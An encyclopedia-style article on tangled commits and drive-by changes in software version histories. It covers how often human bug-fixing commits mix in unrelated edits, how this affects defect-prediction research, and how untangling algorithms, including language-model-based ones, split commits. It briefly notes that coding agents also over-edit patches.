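# Tangled commits and drive-by changes in human version histories and in patches written by coding agents

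## Commits, patches and what makes a change tangled

A tangled commit is a recorded change to a software project that serves two or more separate purposes, such as a bug fix combined with a renamed variable and some reformatting. Programmers make such commits routinely. Researchers have counted them and tried to split them by purpose since at least 2011, because it is hard to learn from a software history full of mixed changes. Coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools to read, edit and test code, now also make changes that nobody asked for, and the models were trained to program partly on such histories.

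### Version control in brief

A version control system, such as Git, keeps the past states of a project's files. A commit is a recorded set of changes to those files, with a message describing them. The lines that a change adds and removes make up a patch, whether or not anyone has committed it, and each contiguous block of changed lines in a patch is a hunk. Later readers can look up who changed a given line and when, and the commit message may explain why. They can also revert a commit, which undoes all of its changes in one step.

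On most teams, someone else checks a programmer's commits before they enter the shared code. The programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits, and the reviewer mainly reads the list of line changes, as gavinr explains in *Clean Pull Request Diffs*. This is code review, which Google defines as review by someone other than the author, often before the code enters the codebase. Google reviews essentially all of its own changes this way.

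Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. Murphy-Hill and Black (2008), in *Refactoring Tools*, give a small Java example in which a method stores the number 128 in a variable named `offset`, and a programmer replaces the variable with the number itself. The reverse change is also a refactoring, and which version is better depends on what the programmer means to do next. A refactoring is therefore not necessarily an improvement, and a reviewer may reasonably not want one.

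### A one-line fix and what came with it

Suppose a website is supposed to show ten search results per page, but a user complains that each page shows only nine. This is an off-by-one error, meaning that a count or boundary is wrong by one. A programmer responds with the patch below. A minus sign marks a line the patch removes, a plus sign marks a line it adds, and unmarked lines stay the same.

```
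File pages.py

  def show_page(items, page, size):
+     if size < 1:
+         raise ValueError("size must be at least 1")
      start = (page - 1) * size
-     stop = start + size - 1
+     stop = start + size
      rows = items[start:stop]
-     tmp = render(rows)
-     return tmp
+     html = render(rows)
+     return html

- def count_pages(items,size):
-     return -(-len(items)//size)
+ def count_pages(items, size):
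+     return -(-len(items) // size)

File home.py

-     top_five = show_page(results, 1, 6)
+     top_five = show_page(results, 1, 5)

File test_pages.py

+ def test_first_page_is_full():
+     assert show_page(list(range(25)), 1, 10) == render(list(range(10)))
```

In Python, `items[start:stop]` excludes the item at position `stop`, so the old line, which subtracted one, cut off the last result. The patch has six hunks.

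| Hunk | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected `stop` line | Required | Without it every page still lacks a result |
| Home page asks for 5 results, no longer 6 | Supporting | Somebody had worked around the bug there; after the fix the "top five" would number six |
| New test | Supporting | It would catch the bug if it came back, but it corrects nothing |
| Check on `size` | Supporting or unrelated | It concerns the same calculation, but no user reported a bad page size |
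| `tmp` becomes `html` | Unrelated | The new name is clearer and the behaviour is the same |
| Spaces in `count_pages` | Unrelated | The function has no part in the bug |

Nobody would call the patch tangled if it held only the corrected line, but most people would once they saw the new spacing in `count_pages`. The supporting hunks are harder to classify. A strict reader who counts only lines that correct the fault will treat the test and the home page change as extras, while a working programmer will say that a fix isn't finished if it breaks the home page. Colleagues may also disagree about the input check. One may see it as correcting a second boundary mistake in the same function, and another as adding new behaviour that could crash a page that passes zero.

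The same disagreement turns up when researchers label real commits. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) reports on 3,498 bug-fixing commits from Java projects, in which four people independently labelled every changed line. They could mark a line as part of the fix, whitespace, documentation, refactoring, a test change, or an unrelated improvement, and a label stood if at least three of the four agreed. In production code (the program itself, without tests and examples), they failed to reach that agreement on 14.3% of lines. Random slips would have produced far fewer such lines. The labellers mostly disagreed over whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring, or an improvement the fix didn't need. Herbold and colleagues also review an older study by Kirinuki and colleagues, which found that tangled changes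 consisted mostly of logging, condition checks like the one on `size`, and refactorings.

Other researchers define a single change by the developer's task. Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, describe a developer who fixes a bug, implements a requested feature and cleans up some code, then commits all three together. They accept that a developer may see correcting a typo as part of a fix, but they do not want refactored code to count as fixed. When they sorted real commits, they labelled a commit as tangled or single-purpose only if they had no doubt, and left the rest undecided.

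People can disagree even about whether a change is a refactoring. *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black, 2009) mentions a developer who deletes code that she knows will never run. She considers this a refactoring, but it may look to an outsider like the removal of a feature.

How much tangling matters depends on what the commit is used for. Herbold and colleagues distinguish benign from problematic tangling, and the same hunk can be either. The rename in `pages.py` is harmless for research that predicts which files contain bugs, because that file did contain the bug. It is a problem for a program-repair system that learns from past fixes, because the system would learn to mix repairs with other changes. New tests are benign for both purposes, and adding them with a fix is good practice.

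Tangling can cause problems for developers too, although Herzig and Zeller thought it caused none in development itself. Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015), in *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, note that it makes commits harder to review, merge and revert. In the example, if the new check on `size` crashes a page, reverting the commit removes the check but also undoes the fix for the missing search result.

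### Drive-by changes, flossing and root canals

A drive-by change is a small change outside the stated task, which the author makes because they are already working in that code. The rename and the new spacing in the example both qualify. Roger in Technology (2014), a programmer's blog, describes a typical case in which the programmer removed a method's questionable default implementation, got a compile error, and traced it to an obsolete method that still expected a filename where newer code used a file handle. The post calls such refactors fun because they are usually small, self-motivated and about quality. Blodgett (2023), in *Clean Pull Requests*, calls this habit "opportunistic refactoring" and likes it, but admits that the resulting pull request can confuse a reviewer.

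Open-source maintainers also use "drive-by" to describe a contributor who sends one pull request and never returns. That sense doesn't depend on what the patch contains, so it covers someone whose only patch is a focused fix. Here the term always refers to the change, including tidying that a long-time maintainer does in passing.

Drive-by changes and tangled commits overlap but are different. A programmer who tidies a function in passing can avoid a tangled commit by committing the cleanup separately. A tangled commit can also consist entirely of planned work, as when Herzig and Zeller's developer commits her three tasks together. Untangling means dividing the changes in a commit into groups that each serve one purpose. A tangled refactoring is a refactoring inside a commit or patch whose stated purpose is something else. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this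 term from human commits to coding agents' patches.

Most of this literature describes refactoring habits with two terms that Murphy-Hill and Black took from dentistry. Floss refactoring is frequent, mixed in with other programming, and keeps healthy code healthy. Root-canal refactoring is infrequent, takes a long stretch with few or no other changes, and repairs code that has gone bad. They report that experts recommend floss refactoring. Martin Fowler, whose book popularized refactoring, advises programmers to refactor all the time in little bursts and opposes setting time aside for it. Programmers seem to agree in practice. *Industry Experiences with Large-Scale Refactoring* (2022) notes that several studies of commit histories and editor use found more floss refactoring than root-canal refactoring.

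Flossing is a way of working, while tangling is a property of the recorded history, so a programmer can floss and still commit the refactorings separately. Researchers tend to conflate the two because they can see only the history. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, for instance, treated the time between two commits by one programmer as a session, and counted the programmer as flossing if the session contained both a refactoring and a change in behaviour. But they also describe flossing as a means to a specific end, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug. A rename made during a bug fix that doesn't help fix the bug meets the session test but doesn't fit that description.

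### Why developers tangle

Few people tangle commits out of carelessness alone. Goulding (2012), in *refactor and make changes in different commits*, objects to the practice but attributes it to good programmers' drive to keep improving code. Cleanup is also easiest while the code is open and the programmer has it in mind. A separate pull request for a few tidied lines means interrupting a colleague to review them. In *The "2-Minute Rule" of Code Cleanup*, chanind (2019) argues that the programmer will more likely get distracted and never make the change, and therefore defends adding cleanups of under two minutes to unrelated work. Goldberg similarly suggests that a small change may be worth keeping in the first pull request if filing an issue and reviewing a second one would take longer than the change adds to the first. Some projects' written rules allow this for something as small as a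 local variable name.

Splitting also takes effort. Dias and colleagues observe that when developers are ready to share their work, they usually find that they have done more than one thing. Committing after each small step would avoid this but would constantly interrupt the work. Git lets a programmer choose which changed lines to commit first, but a file holds only the latest version of each line. Suppose the programmer in the example had corrected the `stop` line and then renamed `stop` to `end`. The file would now read `end = start + size`, and the programmer could not commit the correction without the rename by choosing lines. A careless selection can also produce code that does not run, such as the beginning of a function without its end.

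Some changes need existing code to be restructured before they can go in. Public Object (2023) contrasts easy changes, which add something new such as a screen, with hard ones, which transform what exists, such as splitting a database table. The hard ones tend to involve refactoring. Murphy-Hill and Black give an example from Java's standard library, which arranged its data stream classes by both direction (input or output) and kind of storage. Supporting video would have needed two new classes with much the same code, but only one after a refactoring that separates direction from storage. Usage data from the Eclipse editor fits this account. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that programming sessions that included refactoring contained, on average, 71% of a programmer's edits, and concluded that programmers commonly refactor to prepare for large changes.

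Programmers can avoid a tangled commit by committing such preparation separately. jvt.me's *Prefactoring* (2022) recommends this, and often a separate pull request that colleagues can merge before the feature is finished. It works best when the programmer sees the need in advance, because someone who discovers it halfway through a fix already has both kinds of edit in the same files. Chen and Hayashi (2026) note in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* that refactorings mixed into a commit sometimes improve irrelevant code and sometimes form a step towards a larger change. An outsider who reads the history later will have trouble telling the two apart.

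### The same terms for coding agents

All of these terms also apply to coding agents, since agents produce patches, and two more terms are specific to agents. The agent framework is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and sequence of steps. Over-editing means changing more code than the requested fix needs. In the example, at least the rename and the new spacing would count as over-editing.

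Much of the evidence about agents comes from issue-resolution benchmarks such as SWE-bench. These benchmarks give an agent a real bug report or feature request and the project's code, then run tests on the patch it returns. Each task also has a reference patch, the human-written solution that many papers call the gold patch and that Tian and colleagues use as their standard of a correct resolution. Programmers wrote these reference patches in the ordinary course of work, and the patches can be tangled.

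## How often human commits are tangled

Researchers have counted tangling mostly in bug fixes and in open-source Java projects. Herzig and Zeller observe that an outsider can hardly judge whether a change is tangled without a document, such as a bug report, that explains what the change was for. Estimates range from 7% of bug-fixing commits to half of the files those commits change. Well over half of the changed lines in a typical bug-fixing commit do something other than fix the bug. Much of the difference between these figures comes from what each study counted. Nobody has a comparably careful figure for commits in general.

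### Counting commits

Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 commits from five Java projects: ArgoUML, Google Web Toolkit, Jaxen, JRuby and XStream. They included only commits whose messages mentioned at least one resolved issue report, such as a bug report or feature request. They read both the messages and the code, and labelled a commit as tangled if its message named two separate reports or mentioned extra work such as formatting or cleanup.

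Of 3,047 bug-fixing commits, they judged 298 tangled and 251 single-purpose, and left the other 2,498 undecided because their rule was not to label doubtful commits. The tangled commits are 10% of the total and 54% of those they could classify. If every undecided commit were tangled, the share of the total would be 92%.

Their abstract gives "up to 15%" of bug fixes, but the rates in their own table range from 7.1% in JRuby to 19.8% in ArgoUML. *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2015), the extended version of the study, corrects this to 7–20%. All of these are lower bounds. Jaxen is the only project in which they could classify every bug fix as tangled or not, and 5 of its 31 fixes (16%) were tangled, though that is a small sample.

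About 73% of the tangled commits combined exactly two tasks, and roughly 90% combined three or fewer. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, likewise reports that over 90% of tangled commits involve three or fewer concerns.

Herbold and colleagues review several smaller counts. In *Filtering noise in mixed-purpose fixing commits to improve defect prediction and localization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2013) found that developers had committed 297 of 1,296 bug fixes (23%) from eight projects together with enhancements, restructuring or documentation. Tao and Kim found that 78 of 453 commits (17%) were tangled while preparing data to test a code review tool, but it is unclear how they chose the 453.

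In two studies, Kirinuki and colleagues used an automatic rule to pick out 102 suspicious commits from 3,000 and read only those. They judged 48 tangled and 30 not tangled, and left 24 undecided. Nobody checked the other 2,898, so the studies give no overall rate, and 48 out of 3,000 is not evidence of a much lower one.

Tangling may be rarer when people edit short pieces of code outside version control. *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to recommend code maintenance changes* (2020) looked at edits that people made to Stack Overflow answers in response to comments. Two labellers found that 11% of 1,482 such edits were tangled.

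### Counting files and lines

In a count of commits, a fix with one renamed variable counts the same as a fix with a whole new feature, so some researchers have counted the files in each commit. Kochhar and colleagues sampled the fixes for 100 bugs and found that 140 of 498 file changes, or 28%, did nothing to correct the bug. Mills and colleagues found that this was true of 50% of 2,311 file changes in the fixes for 803 bugs in fifteen Java projects.

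The 50% figure is probably too high. Mills and colleagues were studying bug localization, which means finding the faulty code from a bug report. Code that doesn't exist yet can't be found this way, so they counted every pure addition as an extra. But programmers often fix bugs by adding code, such as a missing check. Herbold and colleagues put the true share in that data between 32% and 50%, depending on how many of the additions were fixes.

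Herzig and colleagues report that Dallmeier reduced bug fixes from two open-source projects to a set of changes that was enough to make the tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements were needed. This method doesn't rely on a labeller's judgement, but any part of a fix that no test covers will look unnecessary.

Herbold and colleagues produced the most detailed count. They studied 3,498 bug-fixing commits, including every eligible one from 23 projects and some from five more. All the projects belong to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many mature Java projects. Sixty-four people helped label the commits, and the finished data contains 289,904 changed lines. Each label needed three of four votes, and the lines divided as follows.

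| Label | All changed lines | Production code only |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreement, at least one vote for "bug fix" | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| No agreement, no vote for "bug fix" | 6.0% | 3.1% |

These percentages pool the lines of all commits. Herbold and colleagues also calculated the fix's share of the changed lines in each commit. The median share was 25% for all changed lines and 75% for changed lines in production code. The production median is much higher than the pooled 49.2% because many commits consist almost entirely of the fix, while a long tail of others contain little of it. That tail lowers the pooled figure, in which large commits count most, but has little effect on the median.

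The paper gives two sets of ranges around these medians. Its abstract estimates that 17–32% of all changes in bug-fixing commits fix the bug, rising to 66–87% in production code. The body gives 22–38% and 69–93%, with the upper figures assuming that every disputed line was part of the fix. In both sets, the fix accounts for a minority of the lines changed in a typical bug-fixing commit but most of those changed in production code.

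### Why the counts diverge

Suppose a project has four bug-fixing commits, each with five lines that correct a bug in one program file. Commit A contains nothing else. Commits B and C each add a 20-line test file. Commit D also adds 20 lines of tests and tidies 20 lines in two other program files.

| Commit | Fix lines | Cleanup lines | Test lines | Program files | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
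| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 1 |

A researcher who wants to know how much of this history is "not the fix" can get six different answers.

| Unit | Tests count as extras | Tests left out |
|---|---|---|
| Commits with any extras | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Files with no part of the fix | 5 of 9 (56%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
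| Lines outside the fix | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

All six are correct. The commit count depends most on how tests are treated, because B and C change from tangled to clean when the researcher leaves tests out. The file count also depends on where the cleanup is. If the programmer had tidied 20 lines in the same file as the fix in D, the number of program files without any fix would be zero instead of two, while the counts of commits and lines would stay the same.

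Herbold and colleagues applied different definitions to their own data to check whether such choices could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Herzig and Zeller seem not to have counted documentation or whitespace changes as tangling. Under a similar rule, tangling affected 12–35% of the bugs, which is consistent with a lower bound of 15%. That range would also be consistent with the 23% that Nguyen and colleagues found, if their study ignored tests and other code outside the program itself. Herbold and colleagues then counted changed Java files, including tests, as Mills and colleagues had, and got 39–48%, within the earlier range of 32–50%. They could not reproduce the 28% from Kochhar and colleagues.

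The match is fairly convincing for files but weaker for commits, because 12–35% is a wide range and a lower bound is compatible with almost any higher number.

### What gets mixed in, and what labellers dispute

Tests and documentation are the most common additions to a bug fix. Within production code, Herbold and colleagues found documentation changes in 49.4% of commits and whitespace changes in 46.9%. The labellers agreed on a refactoring in only 7.8% of commits and on an unrelated improvement in 2.9%. When a commit included refactoring, it could make up much of the patch, though usually less than about 60% of the production lines.

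Earlier studies ranked the additions differently. Herbold and colleagues used a table by Nguyen and colleagues to calculate figures of 4.9% for unrelated improvements, 3.5% for documentation, 1.8% for formatting and 1.1% for refactoring, but Nguyen and colleagues had sorted only about half of their commits by type. Mills and colleagues attributed 31% of tangled file changes to tests, 9% to refactoring and 8% to documentation. Nearly all of the rest were the source code additions they had flagged by rule.

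Disagreement among labellers makes refactoring and unrelated improvements hard to count. In the data from Herbold and colleagues, labellers agreed that about 4% of production lines were one or the other. If every disputed line were too, the share would be about 22%. Herbold and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted both kinds of change. They also suggest that earlier studies may have overcounted them, because fewer people labelled each change and the disagreement could not be detected.

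They tested whether simple mistakes could account for the disputed lines. When three labellers agreed and the fourth did not, they treated the odd vote as a slip, and so estimated that a labeller slips on 9% of production lines. If slips are independent, the chance that exactly two of four labellers slip on the same line is

6 × 0.09² × 0.91² ≈ 0.04.

The 6 is the number of ways to choose two people from four. Slips should therefore leave about 4% of production lines without three matching votes, far below the 14.3% in the table. In a survey of labellers who had labelled at least 200 commits, 55% said they had been unsure about 11–20% of their lines.

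A line can be hard to label even when everyone understands the fix. In one recurring case, a program crashes because it calls `a.foo()` when `a` is empty. A programmer fixes this by putting the call inside a new `if` block that first checks `a`, and the patch shows the call as a changed line although only its indentation is different. If the programmer had instead added a check above the call that leaves the function early, the patch would not show the call as changed. Most labellers counted the indented call as part of the fix.

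The purposes of a change can be equally hard to separate. Herzig and colleagues argue that if a misleading method name caused a bug, renaming the method is part of the fix. A labeller who sees only the rename might well call it refactoring.

### What tangling does to research on bugs

Researchers who study bugs often collect the commits that mention a bug report and assume that every change in them is part of the fix. They then count a file's bugs as the number of bug reports linked to commits that changed it. In the earlier example of the missing search result, they would count one bug each for `pages.py` and `home.py`, although only `pages.py` contained the bug.

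Herzig and Zeller measured the effect by splitting the tangled commits they had identified and counting the bugs again. The bug count changed for an average of 16.6% of source files, with a range of 10–38% across projects. After the split, an average of 17.4% of the files originally listed as having the most bugs no longer belonged on that list, with a range of 6–50%. Both averages are harmonic means, which give more weight to lower values.

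They describe the 16.6% as a minimum because they left every undecided commit as it was. The corrected counts also contain errors, since they came from an automatic splitting algorithm that put about a fifth of the changes in the wrong group in tests on artificial two-task commits. When a commit mixed a bug fix with other work, the researchers treated the part with the fewest changes as the fix.

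A wrong bug count does not necessarily spoil a prediction. Herzig and colleagues used six machine-learning methods to train models that predict bugs from the dependencies between files. For each of 100 random splits, they trained on two-thirds of the files and tested on the rest, once with the original bug counts and once with the corrected ones.

Models that only predicted whether a file had any bugs performed about the same with either set of counts. Splitting the commits changed the count for many files but brought it to zero for only 1.5–7.1% of the files that originally had bugs. A file that goes from four bugs to three is still classified as buggy. Herzig and colleagues also cite work by Kim and colleagues, in which predictions became significantly worse when 20–35% of the labels were wrong in each direction, a much higher error rate than tangling caused.

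The corrected counts made more difference to models that estimated how likely each file was to have bugs. The researchers ranked the files by the model's estimate and checked how many of the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% were also at the top by actual bug count. *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* reports statistically significant gains in accuracy of 5–200%, and the median gain was 16.4%. These are relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 10% to 30% would count as a 200% gain. With either set of counts, the models found none of the top 5% of files in JRuby and XStream.

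These gains may overstate the benefit of cleaner training data. The models trained on corrected counts were also tested on corrected counts, so some of the improvement could come from an easier test. The gain also didn't simply increase with the amount of tangling. Google Web Toolkit had one of the lowest rates of tangled commits but the largest gain. Herzig and colleagues suspect that it matters more whether the tangled commits combine a bug fix with other kinds of work.

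They also mention mislabeled bug reports as a larger source of error. In another study, Herzig and colleagues checked more than 7,000 reports filed as bugs and found that many asked for features or improvements. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective based on these reports had never had a bug. Researchers who split every tangled commit but trust the report labels will still get badly wrong counts.

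Herbold and colleagues also quantified their distinction between benign and problematic tangling. For three kinds of research, they estimated what share of the bugs in their data would cause trouble after a researcher had used simple rules to remove changes to tests, documentation and whitespace.

| Research use | Bugs affected | Changed production files affected |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs automatically | 12–35% | 9–32% |
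| Finding the faulty file from a bug report | 9–23% | 7–21% |
| Predicting which code will have bugs | 8–47% | 5–39% |

The low figures come from counting all the disputed lines as fixes, and the high ones from counting them all as unrelated improvements. Finding the faulty file is affected least, because a file counts as a right answer if even one changed line in it corrects the bug. Automatic repair has the highest minimum, since any refactoring or unrelated improvement is a problem for it. Prediction has the widest range because researchers also trace each fix back to the commit that introduced the bug, and a tangled line can lead them to the wrong commit.

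Simple rules still remove most of the tangling, since most of it is in tests, comments and whitespace. Refactoring is harder to filter out. The labelling tool used RefactoringMiner to mark likely refactorings in advance, but the labellers agreed that 21.6% of the marked lines were part of the bug fix, so deleting all the marked lines to clean the data would have removed parts of the fixes. The tool used an early version of RefactoringMiner, and Herbold and colleagues note that a later release may do better.

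Some commits labelled as bug fixes contain no fix. In one Apache project, a developer closed a bug report with a commit that only added tests, because an earlier fix for another bug had already solved the problem. In another project, the commit linked to a bug report changed only the change log, and the fix was in the previous commit.

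## How untangling methods split a commit

An untangling method takes the changes in a commit, which may be lines, hunks, or smaller units such as an added method call, and groups them by purpose, putting each change in exactly one group. Every method relies on clues about whether two changes are related because, as Herzig and Zeller point out, no program can decide this in general. Deciding it would require predicting whether a given change has any effect on a given problem.

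Researchers score a method by comparing its groups with a partition they treat as correct. Herzig and Zeller match each proposed group to a correct one so that the matched groups overlap as much as possible, then count the changes in the right group. If a commit has nine changes and two are in the wrong group, the score is 7/9, or 78%. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) instead uses the adjusted Rand index, which is based on the pairs of changes that are together in both partitions. It corrects for chance, so perfect agreement scores 1 and random grouping scores about 0.

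### Voting on pairs of changes

Herzig and Zeller built the first algorithm of this kind, for Java. It considers two changes at a time and combines the opinions of five predictors, which they call confidence voters. The voters look at:

- how many lines separate the changes, if they are in the same file
- how far apart their packages are, if they are in different files (a package is Java's equivalent of a folder)
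- how closely the changed methods are connected by calls
- whether both changes read or write the same variable
- how often past commits changed the two files together

The algorithm combines the votes into one score per pair of changes. It starts with each change in its own group, merges the two groups with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats. The score between two groups is the highest score between any change in one and any change in the other. Herzig and Zeller chose the maximum because two parts of the same task can have very little in common. The algorithm stops when it reaches a set number of groups or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

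### A clustering worked by hand

Four hunks from the search-results patch illustrate the procedure: the corrected `stop` line (the fix), the home page's change from 6 results to 5, the renaming of `tmp` to `html`, and the new spacing in `count_pages`. Herzig and Zeller's program tracked only added and deleted method calls and definitions, so it would have ignored the corrected `stop` line. This example instead counts each hunk as a change, and its scores are invented.

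| Pair | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, home page | 0.7 | `home.py` calls the function that the fix corrects |
| Fix, rename | 0.6 | Same function, a few lines apart |
| Rename, spacing | 0.5 | Neighbouring lines in one file |
| Fix, spacing | 0.3 | Same file, different functions |
| Home page, rename | 0.3 | Connected by a call, but in different files |
| Home page, spacing | 0.1 | Different files and no call |

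1. The fix and the home page have the highest score, 0.7, so they merge. The new group scores max(0.6, 0.3) = 0.6 with the rename and max(0.3, 0.1) = 0.3 with the spacing.
2. The highest remaining score is 0.6, so the rename joins the fix and the home page. This larger group scores max(0.3, 0.5) = 0.5 with the spacing.
3. The spacing joins at 0.5, and all four changes are in one group again.

The threshold determines where this stops.

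| Threshold | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | Each change alone |
| 0.65 | Fix and home page / rename / spacing |
| 0.55 | Fix, home page and rename / spacing |
| 0.45 | Everything together |

Suppose the programmer wanted two commits, one with the fix and the home page and one with both pieces of cleanup. No threshold produces that result, because the rename has one strong link to the fix, which places it in the fix's group before it can join the spacing.

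Averaging the scores would solve the problem here. After the first merge, the fix and home page would score (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45 with the rename, which is less than the 0.5 between the rename and the spacing, so those two would merge next. The two resulting groups would score (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.325 with each other, and any threshold between 0.325 and 0.5 would give the programmer's two commits. With other scores, averaging could separate changes that belong together.

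The choice of measure also matters. Stopping at 0.55 puts three of the four changes in the right group, a score of 75% by Herzig and Zeller's method. For the adjusted Rand index, the four changes form six pairs. The programmer's partition keeps two pairs together, the algorithm's keeps three together, and they agree on one, the fix and the home page. Chance alone would produce 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 shared pair, so the index is

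(1 − 1) / (2.5 − 1) = 0,

where 2.5 is the average of two and three. The same answer scores 75% on one scale and zero on the other.

In Herzig and Zeller's own tests, the average score was 80% for commits made of two tasks, 66% for three and 58% for four. Even a random division into two groups gets about half the changes right, because the scoring pairs groups with tasks in whichever way fits best. Herzig and Zeller also told the algorithm how many groups to produce. Dias and colleagues object that a tool that helps a developer at commit time doesn't have that number.

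### Following definitions and recording edits

ClusterChanges, which Barnett and colleagues built in 2015 to help reviewers of C# code, uses fewer clues. According to *ChangeBeadsThreader* (Yamashita, Hayashi and Saeki, 2020), it links definitions to their uses. If a commit adds a method in one file and calls it in another, the two changes go together. It also links changes that use the same definition or are in the same method. These links are easy to explain to a reviewer, but they help little with a reworded comment or a setting in a configuration file.

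Dias and colleagues instead used the order in which the developer made the edits as evidence. They worked with Pharo, a programming environment for a dialect of Smalltalk, where a tool can record a change each time the developer saves a method. Unlike a commit, the recording keeps every saved version of a line, so it includes both a correction and a later rename in the same line.

Their tool, EpiceaUntangler, learns from examples how to weigh the evidence. Seven developers agreed to sort all their changes by task for four months. Five didn't have time to do this carefully, so the researchers kept the data from only the other two, one of whom was the paper's first author. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on about 25,000 recorded changes to predict whether two changes belong together.

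The researchers tried thirteen predictors, but three accounted for nearly all of the model's accuracy: the time between two changes, the number of other changes in between, and whether both were in the same class. With only these three, the model classified 95% of pairs correctly when the researchers trained and tested it on the same developer, and over 88% across developers. EpiceaUntangler then merges changes much as in the example above. It chooses a threshold for each commit by looking for a large gap in similarity between one merge and the next.

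Six other developers used the tool in their daily work for two weeks and corrected its suggestions. The median success rate was 91% and the mean was 75%. The mean is lower because the tool did very badly on some commits, and the researchers found no common cause. Because the developers saw the suggested groups before deciding on the right ones, they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, especially as several complained about how many changes they had to check.

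Grouping edits by time fails when a developer switches between tasks. In an eight-edit example from Yamashita and colleagues, a developer adds two logging calls, corrects two method arguments, and then renames two methods, alternating between the two renames. Grouping by time puts the second logging call with the argument corrections, because they happened close together, and mixes up the renames. Yamashita and colleagues doubt that any automatic method can be perfect, since developers don't agree on what a task is. Their tool makes a rough first division and shows the edits on a map of time against location, where the developer can correct the division.

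### Clustering a graph of the program

Most later methods represent the code as a graph. In a program dependence graph, each statement is a node. A data dependence links a statement that computes a value to one that uses it, and a control dependence links a condition to the statements it controls. Flexeme (2020) combines the graphs of the code before and after the commit, adds the names that the dependences involve, and clusters the result step by step.

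UTango (2022) reuses Flexeme's graph but trains a neural network on it. The network turns each changed statement into a list of numbers that reflects its surroundings in the graph, and UTango clusters the statements by those numbers. UTango also detects copied code, since a developer who fixes one copy often fixes the other for the same reason, even though no dependence connects the two copies. HD-GNN (2024) adds a second level to the graph for larger parts of the program, to find links that are not visible between individual statements.

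SmartCommit (2021) connects hunks in a graph, then shrinks the edges between them until it has separate groups, which the developer can adjust. It limits the grouping to avoid compilation errors and orders the commits so that a change comes after any others it requires. Without such rules, a tool could put a call to a new function in one commit and the function itself in the next, so the first commit would not compile.

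Graph methods can group unrelated changes or separate related ones. *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit to the shadow-maint project that changed the type of a variable named `pw` and corrected the name of a function whose result is stored in `pw`. The paper treats these as separate fixes, one for a compiler warning and one for a typo, but a graph method will probably group them because they share a variable.

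*LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite mistake. A commit to Elasticsearch extended a test to create, query and delete a new search index. Each step is in a different loop and refers to the index only by its name in a string, so no dependence connects the three changes.

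Hou and colleagues also sampled commits from two C# projects and looked for changes that belong together but have no data or control dependence. They found some in 71% of commits in one project and 62% in the other. The people who labelled these commits were designing a method to find such changes, and they counted a commit if it had at least one such pair. The problem therefore seems common, but the figures don't measure how many changes a graph method would put in the wrong group.

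### Using language models to infer the purpose

Hou and colleagues' own method, ColaUntangle, uses three language-model agents. One looks for dependencies in the code, another for changes that are related in meaning, and a third reviews both answers and sends them back for revision. The researchers report improvements of 44% on C# commits and 82% on Java commits over the best earlier method they tested.

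Zhu and colleagues' Atomizer tries to work out the purpose of each change before grouping changes. It first collects changed statements that depend on one another and adds the few unchanged lines needed to understand them. For each such piece, a language model describes in turn what changed, how this affects the program, and why the developer probably did it. It then chooses a category, such as bug fix, refactoring or test, and writes a one-sentence summary.

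A second agent places the pieces one at a time. It considers only existing groups in the same category, compares the summaries, and starts a new group if none fits. A reviewer agent then looks for the purpose that explains most of each group and rejects any piece that doesn't match it. The grouping agent moves the rejected pieces, and the cycle runs up to three times. The reviewer accepted 85% of the C# commits in the first round.

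The category rule can separate changes that most developers would commit together. In the search-results patch, Atomizer would probably label the corrected line a bug fix and the new test a test, so it could never put the two in the same group.

Zhu and colleagues compared Atomizer with older methods on 1,612 tangled C# commits. The table gives the average percentage of statements that each method put in the right group.

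| Method | Changed statements | All statements |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| Herzig and Zeller's algorithm | 28.3% | 62.4% |
| Flexeme | 33.0% | 78.2% |
| UTango | 45.4% | 88.9% |
| HD-GNN | 50.5% | 90.6% |
| Atomizer | 57.0% | 96.7% |

The second column is much higher because it includes statements that the commit didn't change. If a commit changes 5 of 100 statements and a method groups 3 of them correctly, it scores 60% on changed statements but can score 98% on all statements. The first column is more useful, and by that measure even Atomizer puts about four in ten changed statements in the wrong group.

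Herzig and Zeller's algorithm scores 28% here, compared with about 80% in their own tests on two-task commits. The two tests used different programming languages and units of change, so neither figure measures the algorithm's performance in general.

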